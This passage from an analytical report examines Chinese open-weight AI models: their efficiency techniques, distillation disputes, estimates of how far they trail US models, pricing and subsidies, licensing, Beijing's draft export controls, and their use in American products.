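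Alibaba uses a related method, Gated DeltaNet, in Qwen3-Next. The main difference is that Alibaba's method fades stored information at a single rate in each of the parallel units that carry out attention, while Moonshot's uses a separate rate for each row of the table, so the model can keep some information longer.

Developers of another model compared the two methods. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Alibaba's method to Moonshot's raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The test models had only 5 to 15 billion parameters, so the gain might differ in a model the size of K3. But the developers did not invent Moonshot's method, and they adopted it for their own model after the test.

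### Rounding the numbers

Developers have usually stored each weight in 16 bits, so a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. At 4 bits, it takes up about 500. Chips then have less data to move, and those designed for low-precision arithmetic can also do the calculations faster. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so most weights are stored slightly inaccurately.

Labs can reduce the damage from rounding by doing it during training, so that the model learns to work with less exact numbers. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, works natively in 4 bits. He added that Alibaba has pushed hard for 4-bit versions of Qwen, though some research has found that extremely low precision makes models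 worse.

DeepSeek has also moved close to 4 bits per parameter. The July 2026 version of its V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters and takes up 167 gigabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). That is about 4.4 bits per parameter.

American labs and chipmakers are working on 4-bit formats too, but Chan argues that efficiency is more central to research at Chinese labs, largely because they have no choice.

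### Training after the main run

After the main training run, labs use reinforcement learning to make a model better at solving problems. The model attempts a task whose result a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and the lab adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

DeepSeek developed a version of this called GRPO, which needs less computing power. Earlier methods often used a second large model to estimate how well an attempt should go. With GRPO, the lab has the model try the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right, with one point for each correct answer. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts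 less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

This stage took fairly little compute for R1, which DeepSeek made by training the V3 base model further. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10^24 operations in total for V3 and 4.0 × 10^24 for R1, so the extra training added less than a fifth.

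Labs have since relied more on post-training. In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and said it used the same base model as GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 later led all open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. A lab short of chips can therefore improve a model considerably without repeating the main training run, though Z.ai has not said how much computation the post-training took.

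### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for the previous largest open model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Willison (2026) reported that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lost to the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The model can handle a million tokens at once. It uses a new form of attention and also lets later layers draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones. In Moonshot's smaller experiments, the second change matched the performance of a standard design while using 20% less training computation.

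In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, attributes DeepSeek's success with R1 to turning to reasoning models sooner than many American companies. He writes that K3 instead came from scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training tasks, and that Moonshot did this with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI. So Moonshot still relied on scale, and its savings let it build a bigger model than it otherwise could have.

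The weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November. In early December, the model scored higher than any other open-weight model on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Smaller models can also score well. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on another of the firm's indexes in August, as Willison noted. That was one point behind both GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion).

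### The distillation dispute

Chinese labs publish many of their methods, so richer American labs can copy them. Epoch AI's Ho therefore doubts that better algorithms alone can make up for a tenfold shortage of computation. If both sides adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the gap stays at ten to one.

Unlike the other methods, distillation mainly helps the lab that is behind. In the form discussed here, a lab sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model's developer has already paid to work out how to solve the problems.

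The practice is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models, including versions of Qwen 2.5. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%. The distilled Qwen with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A small model can thus pick up much of a larger one's skill, but the results get worse as it shrinks. (Luong's table says that R1 was built on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. That is true only of these smaller versions.)

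The dispute is over labs that collect answers from American models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Chan, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, in which networks of accounts hid who was asking.

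In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China went further, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers. They also said American firms were helping to supply data used to train Chinese models.

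In September 2025, DeepSeek answered an earlier accusation about R1 in a paper in *Nature*. Its researchers said they had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers. They acknowledged that web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1's base model could have learned from them indirectly. This reply came before Anthropic's accusation and does not address the use of Claude.

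Chan told the House committee that the distillation campaigns were serious and that the United States should prevent them, but that they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese labs' papers as genuine.

Those innovations are good evidence that the labs have real expertise. Moonshot would not learn how to design Kimi Delta Attention from Claude's answers. But the innovations are weaker evidence about where a model's skills came from, because a lab could design an efficient model itself and then use Claude's answers to teach it to write code. Chan and the investigators may therefore both be right, since distillation could explain "much" of the progress without explaining all of it.

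Distillation could matter a lot, given the amount of data involved. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Training on 100 billion tokens would also take little compute. For a model that uses 10 billion parameters per token, one pass would take about 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/700 of the total used to train Kimi K2 Thinking.

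Ho guesses that distillation lets a lab come close to frontier models on a wide range of skills with roughly several times less computation, but not ten times less. He doubts that it can replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. American labs can limit the benefit by keeping their strongest models private.

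By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to stop these campaigns. If Chinese labs depended heavily on answers from American models, they should fall further behind as access gets harder. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names the crackdown as one reason the gap could grow to as much as nine months. The gap had not clearly grown by November, when K3.1 Pro came out closer to the frontier than K3 had been. This is only weak evidence against dependence, because Moonshot may have collected its data earlier or found other ways to get it.

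### How far behind the models are

To measure a lag in months, researchers give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. They then find the date when a leading rival first reached the score of a Chinese or open-weight model. The lag is the time between that date and the release of the Chinese or open-weight model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Kimi's weights were released. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since Kimi's release. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on that date with a score of 368.

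Open models have not caught up steadily. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, while R1 was 130 days behind at release and K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of it on this index.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

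The longest recent estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing unit at NIST. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, and it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success depends on the difference between them:

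p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A strong model gets credit for solving tasks that most others fail, and easy tasks do little to separate the leaders. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

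A later CAISI assessment suggests a somewhat shorter lag of about six months. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability | 2023 to January 2026 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
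| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, general ability | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | December 2026 | About 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI's seven-month estimate is an average over three years, including a period when Chinese models were more than a year behind. Raschka's figure describes one model on one day. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro before Moonshot released K3, so its eight-month estimate does not describe the best Chinese model in December.

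The choice of tests matters at least as much. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with American models only two months older. It did much worse on some tests missing from that report, including two whose questions are not public. On one, in which models must rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the other, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

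There is little sign that DeepSeek invented its scores, and CAISI reproduced its result on a well-known science test. SPAR (2026) found that labs' own scores are on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs. Labs' choice of which tests to report seems to be a bigger problem. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* raises the possibility that Chinese models also do worse on unfamiliar tasks, citing Yi, an older Chinese model whose scores fell on new questions.

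Easy tests can hide a gap as well. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%, which left little room for a difference to show. SemiAnalysis recalls that the main tests of 2023 included simple multiple-choice questions. A researcher who kept using such tests would conclude that open models had caught up, when the tests had become too easy for all the good models.

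A gap in points is also hard to convert into months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average 8 points, or four months, behind closed ones in early 2026. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier rises unevenly, and a few strong releases in quick succession can put several points between two models that came out only weeks apart.

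Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measures the gap between open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can handle, based on how long those tasks would take a person. The best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. This is 0.8 of a doubling, and closed models had been doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so open models were about 4.4 months behind. Open models had been doubling theirs every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would reach the level closed models had already reached in about three months.

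Models can also be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months in a test on photographs of furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten through most of 2025. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

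Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best American models on general tests but did far worse on the cybersecurity tests in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took full control by running its own code, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

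The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee wrote that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier. That five-month gap is close to Barry's figure of six to seven months. The danger matters more than the exact length of the lag, because open-weight models will gain more dangerous skills as the frontier advances, even if the lag stays the same.

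Most of these figures count only publicly available models, though Mythos Preview was not on general release. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger models in testing in December 2026, so Chinese models are further behind the best American systems than they are behind the best American products.

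## Why the models are cheap and whether they will stay open

Chinese models are cheap mainly because they cost little to run and many companies compete to sell access to them. Government support and investors' money do more to keep the labs in business than to determine token prices. Most leading Chinese labs still published weights in late 2026, but some kept their best models private or set conditions for large customers. Beijing had also drafted rules that would require developers to get a licence to release the largest models.

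### The fourfold price gap

Luong compares two models that both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index in early 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, about four times as much.

Nobody actually paid either price. Developers charge one rate for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher rate for output tokens, which it writes. Artificial Analysis combines the two on the assumption that a customer sends three input tokens for every output token:

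blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

Moonshot's list prices were $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens. OpenAI's were $1.75 and $14.00.

- Kimi K2.5: (3 × 0.60 + 3.00) / 4 = $1.20
- GPT-5.2: (3 × 1.75 + 14.00) / 4 = $4.81

Luong describes the 3:1 ratio in a footnote as one of "output and input" prices, which sounds like the opposite weighting. That weighting would have given $2.40 and $10.94.

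The price gap depends on the mix of input and output. OpenAI charged 2.9 times as much as Moonshot for input and 4.7 times as much for output. An agent that rereads a long file before each short step uses mostly input, so its user would save closer to two-thirds than three-quarters by choosing Kimi. Many providers also discount input that the model has recently processed, and the blended price does not include this discount.

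American prices have fallen quickly too. Luong leaves OpenAI's older o1 model off her chart because it cost $26.25 per million tokens and scored only 31. GPT-5.2 scored 16 points higher for less than a fifth of the price.

### Price per token and cost per task

A customer wants a finished piece of work, and models use different numbers of tokens to produce one. Some write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Some also fail more often, and the customer pays for the failed attempts:

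cost per finished task = cost of one attempt / chance of success

An example with invented token counts and success rates shows how a threefold difference in the price of an attempt can nearly disappear. If an agent fixing a software bug reads 300,000 tokens and writes 10,000, one attempt costs about 67 cents with GPT-5.2 and 21 cents with Kimi K2.5 at the list prices above. But if Kimi needs twice as many tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, while GPT-5.2 succeeds 90% of the time, each finished task costs about 70 cents with Kimi and 74 cents with GPT-5.2. If a programmer has to spend ten minutes checking each failure, the programmer's time costs more than either model.

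For simple jobs, such as sorting customer messages, both models may succeed almost every time using similar numbers of tokens. The saving is then close to the full difference in price.

By late 2026 the average price gap on OpenRouter was wider, with customers paying about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones. Luong compares equally good models, whereas many of these customers were paying for models stronger than any open one. Their spending shows that they thought the extra ability, or some other feature of the closed models, was worth the money.

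Chinese developers also kept cutting prices during the year. DeepSeek made its 75% price cut on V4 Pro permanent in May. In October the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported a 70% cut for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash.

### Where the low prices come from

Models that use few parameters per token and store little of the text need less chip time for each request. This lowers the cost of serving a customer in any country, with or without a subsidy.

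Open weights push the price of a model towards the cost of running it. Once Moonshot has published a model, any company with enough chips can sell access to it. These companies did not pay for the training, so they can profit at any price above the running cost, and Moonshot cannot charge much more unless it offers a better service. OpenAI faces no such rivals for GPT-5.2 because it decides who may sell the model.

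American hosts also offer a rough test of how much subsidies matter, because they don't get cheap electricity from a Chinese province. If they can profitably sell a Chinese model at about the developer's own price, subsidies aren't needed to explain that price. The test is imperfect because a host may be selling at a loss to win customers.

Competition inside China is fierce even among closed models. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes price wars that have wiped out profit margins across the industry. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Chinese commentators call this *neijuan*, or involution, competition that exhausts everyone and leaves no one better off. Luong adds that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which gives the labs another reason to keep prices low at home.

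State support also helps keep prices low, but some of the best-known subsidies can explain only a small part of the price. Luong says that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. 商傳媒's *中國AI全球戰略佈局* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, links discounts of that size to data centres that use Chinese chips.

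Electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. Suppose an AI chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the chip rents for $2 an hour. The power costs about 11 cents an hour, so a discount that halved the electricity bill would save less than 3% of the rent. The discount would be worth more with less efficient chips, but some of it would only offset the extra power they use.

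Luong also notes that data centres in these regions were only 20–30% utilised. At 25% utilisation, chips cost four times as much per unit of work as they would at full use, which can easily outweigh the saving on power.

Governments also help customers pay for API access and model licences. This makes AI cheaper for Chinese users who qualify, but it doesn't directly lower the price for a developer in California. A subsidy for buyers usually lets sellers charge more, though the extra business may also help them use their chips more fully.

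### Losses and who pays for them

A lab can make a profit on every request and still lose a lot of money, because it also has to pay for research, training and staff. MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their accounts make it possible to separate the profit or loss on requests from these other costs.

MiniMax reported in its listing documents that it lost $512 million on revenue of $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. Much of the loss came from an accounting item, the rising value of shares held by early investors. Its adjusted loss was $186 million, about three and a half times its revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, was about 23%. MiniMax was therefore not selling below the cost of running its models overall, though most of its revenue came from consumer apps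 rather than API access.

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan, about twelve times its revenue of 191 million yuan. The gross margin on its cloud business, which includes API access, was about zero, so Zhipu was charging those customers roughly what it cost to serve them. That left little or nothing from cloud sales to pay for the next model.

These figures predate the price cuts of 2026. They are consistent with the finding of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China that leading Chinese developers sustain "heavy losses" while offering prices that American developers struggle to match. The committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help the Chinese developers do this.

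Private investors have helped as well. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed, according to Luong, and its share price doubled on the first day. OpenAI also lost billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025, so large losses alone are not a sign of a state plan.

Much of the public money comes from local governments that compete with each other. Lin counts more than thirty provincial-level governments backing their own AI companies, sometimes in other provinces. Zhipu, for example, raised $257 million in a run of state-backed funding in early 2025. This money lets a lab survive losses that would force others to raise prices or close, though it does not pay for a particular discount. If the funding stopped, the companies selling at or below cost would have to charge more, but rival hosts could go on selling the open models already published at whatever it costs to run them.

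### Why a company would give its weights away

A little-known lab can become famous by publishing a good model. Luong writes that popular open models help new companies attract talent, investors and customers, and gives Moonshot and MiniMax as examples. Developers abroad can try an open model before they have any reason to trust the company behind it.

Open weights also make Chinese models acceptable to some customers who distrust China. A bank in Europe may refuse to send customer records to a server in Beijing but agree to run the same model on its own machines. The developer earns nothing directly from this, but the bank would not have paid for a closed Chinese model either.

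A shortage of chips makes releasing models openly more attractive. Moonshot may not have enough computing power to serve every foreign customer, but American hosts can serve them using their own. Alibaba has an additional reason to publish Qwen, because its large cloud business can earn money by renting computers to companies that use the model.

Sharing also saves money. Luong cites Wang Zhe of Beihang University and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who argue that open models let companies explore different technical paths and spread the cost of development. A lab that publishes gives up some secrets but can learn from what its rivals publish.

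### A state strategy of dependence?

The two House committees see the same behaviour as a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They point out that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In this account, China wins customers with low prices, and the labs start charging once it is hard for those customers to leave.

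There is good evidence that the Chinese government wants influence through open models. Luong traces official support for open-source AI platforms to the 2017 national AI plan, and the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have funded open-source AI. According to 商傳媒's account of the Bruegel analysis, the use of Chinese AI abroad is also meant to promote Chinese chips. DeepSeek has adapted V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips, so a popular model could in time bring customers to those chips.

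The evidence that the state directs the labs' prices and releases is weaker. ByteDance cut the price of a closed model by 99% in 2024 while competing for business customers in China, so a plan to make foreigners dependent on open models does not explain the cut. Lin argues that market forces drive China's progress in AI as much as the state does, and that Beijing struggles to impose order on competing companies and provinces. A development plan in Anhui province cites regional competition as the reason for its AI investments.

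Open weights are also a poor way to lock in customers, because anyone who already has the files can keep using them, hire another host or train the model further. Dependence comes more from habit and from the work of adapting software to a particular model. The committees estimate that replacing derivative models can take months. That is a real burden, but customers who build products around a closed American model face it too, and they cannot keep a copy of the model.

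Luong does not settle whether China's openness is a "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". Her evidence partly supports both explanations. Official support for open source is older than the American chip controls, which suggests preference. But the shortage of chips and foreign distrust made openness more useful to the labs. The labs' reasons for openness can weaken, because a famous lab with plenty of chips and loyal customers gains less by giving its next model away.

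### Signs of closing

Some leading Chinese models were never open. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max only through its own services, although it publishes many smaller Qwen models. Luong uses Qwen3-Max as her example of the largest Chinese training run, so the most expensive Chinese model in her comparison is not one of the open models that the paper is about. ByteDance has also kept its main Doubao models closed. A company can use free small models to attract developers and charge for its best one.

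Licences are another way to earn money from large customers. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. In 2025, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 added a requirement that products display the model's name if they had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The House committees report that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

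Such terms also exist outside China. Meta's Llama licences have long required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. These terms make "open" a less reliable description, because a start-up can adopt a model freely but need a new agreement once it has grown. A licence change normally applies only to new versions, so users of an earlier version keep the terms they accepted.

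The accounts of MiniMax and Zhipu show why the labs might want such terms, since both now have public shareholders and need much more revenue to pay for their research. The committees conclude that "the monetization phase has begun". The new licences are some evidence for this, but the repeated price cuts of 2026 suggest that most developers were still more concerned with keeping customers than with raising prices.

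The government has its own reasons to keep models in China. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to its later story *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reprinted by AsiaOne. The talks also covered models the companies had not yet released.

### Beijing's draft export rules

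On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The notice from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), lists 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in solar power and biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

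Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer based on the annex to the notice, gives the tests for a restricted model. A developer would need a licence if the model met any one of them:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The computation test would cover few of the Chinese models described so far. Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen3-Max is less than a sixth of the threshold. The size test would cover more models. Chan Ho-him (2026) notes in the Associated Press report *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, though the ministries name no models.

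The ranking test is the hardest to predict. It could cover a small model that performs very well, and it could stop covering a model when rivals improve. A new model usually isn't publicly ranked until after its release, so a developer would have to guess its rank from its own tests. The outcome would also depend on which evaluations officials counted as mainstream.

The ministries would ban the export of models that are trained on "core data", the category that Chinese law protects most strictly, and offered as a service. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence whatever their size, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

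华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's questions and answers in full. In them, the ministry explains that how the rules apply to models would depend on whether restricted technology moves out of China.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Light version running on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
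| Technology already public through open release | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence required |

The draft therefore covers open weights, but only new releases of models that meet one of the tests. The ministry describes the automatic licence as almost immediate, with a company free to go ahead once it has reported the export, and presents this as support for open source. But a developer that sold the same model only through an API would need no licence. The extra step is small, but it gives companies already thinking of closing a model one more reason to do so.

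The government has also given security reasons. The ministries would ban exports of AI technology that writes and alters malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find software flaws. A general model can do both well. GLM-5.3, for example, led open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. If officials applied these entries to general models, they could restrict an open release even if the model fell below the thresholds for size and computation.

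The ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. 玉渊谭天 reports that officials began work on it in the first half of 2026, consulted leading companies and changed some of the AI entries as the industry developed. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated.

### What is already in force

The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Token Runner found no final list by 28 October. From the day of the announcement until the final list is in force, a company must register before it exports any technology in the draft, including by licensing it for use abroad. The company must judge for itself whether its technology is covered.

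Registration requires a company to inform the government, not to ask for permission. The company must describe the technology, its use, its expected value, the recipient and the destination. These requirements suit a contract with one buyer better than an open release, which anyone in the world can download.

The early cases went smoothly. *玉渊谭天* reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered some of its models for these purposes, according to Token Runner. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so this was not the company's first permission to operate abroad.

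Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared. It was the strongest open-weight model in the world, so the new rules had not stopped Chinese labs from releasing their best models.

They do give Beijing a way to stop it later. Officials now learn of important releases in advance, and under the final rules they could delay or refuse a licence they previously granted automatically. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is not shutting off the models now but is making clear that it can.

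The ministry has also promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in 2026 and which had 38 signatories by early September. If Beijing tightened the rules, it could still share technology with friendly countries. This arrangement fits the House committees' reading better than most of the labs' behaviour does, because it would let the state decide who gets access.

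### What a withdrawal would change

A company that has downloaded a Chinese model could keep running it after an export ban. The model runs without a connection to the developer, and Beijing cannot delete copies on foreign servers. The user's legal position would depend on the licence. Many Qwen models use Apache 2.0, which grants copyright permission that the developer cannot revoke as long as the user follows its terms.

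The user would not get later versions or the developer's fixes. Engineers could still fine-tune the model or add protections around it, but a model that was competitive in December 2026 would probably look dated a year later.

People who use a Chinese model through its developer's API depend more on the developer than people who run the model themselves, because the developer could raise prices or cut them off. If the weights are public, API users can move to another host, perhaps with little change to their software. Customers of a closed model such as Qwen3-Max would have to switch to a different model.

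If Chinese releases stopped completely, developers starting new projects would need another source of strong open models. Amazon's Ergo was only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December 2026, so a complete stop then would have set users of the largest models back by months at first. They would also have lost some of the competition that keeps prices down.

Most new derivatives on Hugging Face come from Qwen, so a halt to new Qwen releases would affect many more developers than the loss of one very large model. But a Qwen model with seven billion parameters has less than 1% of the number in the draft's size test and is unlikely to rank in the world's top ten. Alibaba could go on publishing it without a licence unless the model's training data or intended use brought it under another entry. The draft would therefore leave the small base models that Luong's argument about Chinese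 industry depends on largely untouched.

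## How open release feeds further development

A lab that publishes its weights can learn from other developers' public work, and it gains a reputation that attracts staff and customers. It usually gets neither data nor private improvements from companies that run the model on their own servers. American companies can use the same weights and papers as Chinese ones. The first loop therefore gives China a limited advantage, most of which probably comes from Chinese labs learning from each other's experiments.

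### Publishing and adapting a model

When a lab first publishes a model, it gets little back except attention. According to *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks open release leaves the company's competitive position intact because running a frontier model well is hard and running it very cheaply is harder. This difficulty probably protects DeepSeek better against small start-ups than against large cloud companies, which have plenty of chips and engineers.

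Other developers then adapt the model. Luong writes that an open base model lets them do this in days instead of months. As an example of labs refining each other's work, she cites R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into one of Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek reported that the distilled model could beat o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on the roughly 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 takes about 8 × 10^20 operations per pass (6 × 32 billion × 4 billion), roughly 1/5,000 of the computation that went into R1. This excludes the computation R1 used to write the answers, but DeepSeek still avoided nearly all the computation needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model from scratch, because Alibaba had already trained one.

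Alibaba could download the new model like anyone else and see how much R1's answers had improved Qwen. It also got some publicity, since the model has Qwen in its name. Luong's example shows that one lab can build cheaply on another's model, but she offers no evidence that Alibaba used DeepSeek's version to improve a later Qwen, which a feedback loop would require.

Her second example is Tarsier2-Recap-7b, ByteDance's video captioning tool. ByteDance started from Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that can interpret images and video as well as text. That model could already recognise objects and connect them with words, so ByteDance only had to train it to describe clips well. People can use these descriptions to search a video library or train a video generator.

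Alibaba could get more back in this case because ByteDance published Tarsier's weights. Alibaba could use Tarsier to caption a large set of videos and then train its next vision model on the captions. It would not see the clips that ByteDance runs through its own copy. ByteDance published this specialised tool, built on a rival's model, but kept its main Doubao models closed.

Tarsier's popularity may also have helped Alibaba. The Qwen model Tarsier is built on ranked fifth on the Commission staff's list of most downloaded models. Some developers may have found the Qwen model through Tarsier, though they could equally have chosen it on its own merits.

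### Chinese models in American products

Many companies adapt a model and never publish the result. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported on three American examples. The news agency report *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) and *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describe how the companies used the models.

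| Company | Chinese model | Use | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host conversations a day, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | Servers in the United States |
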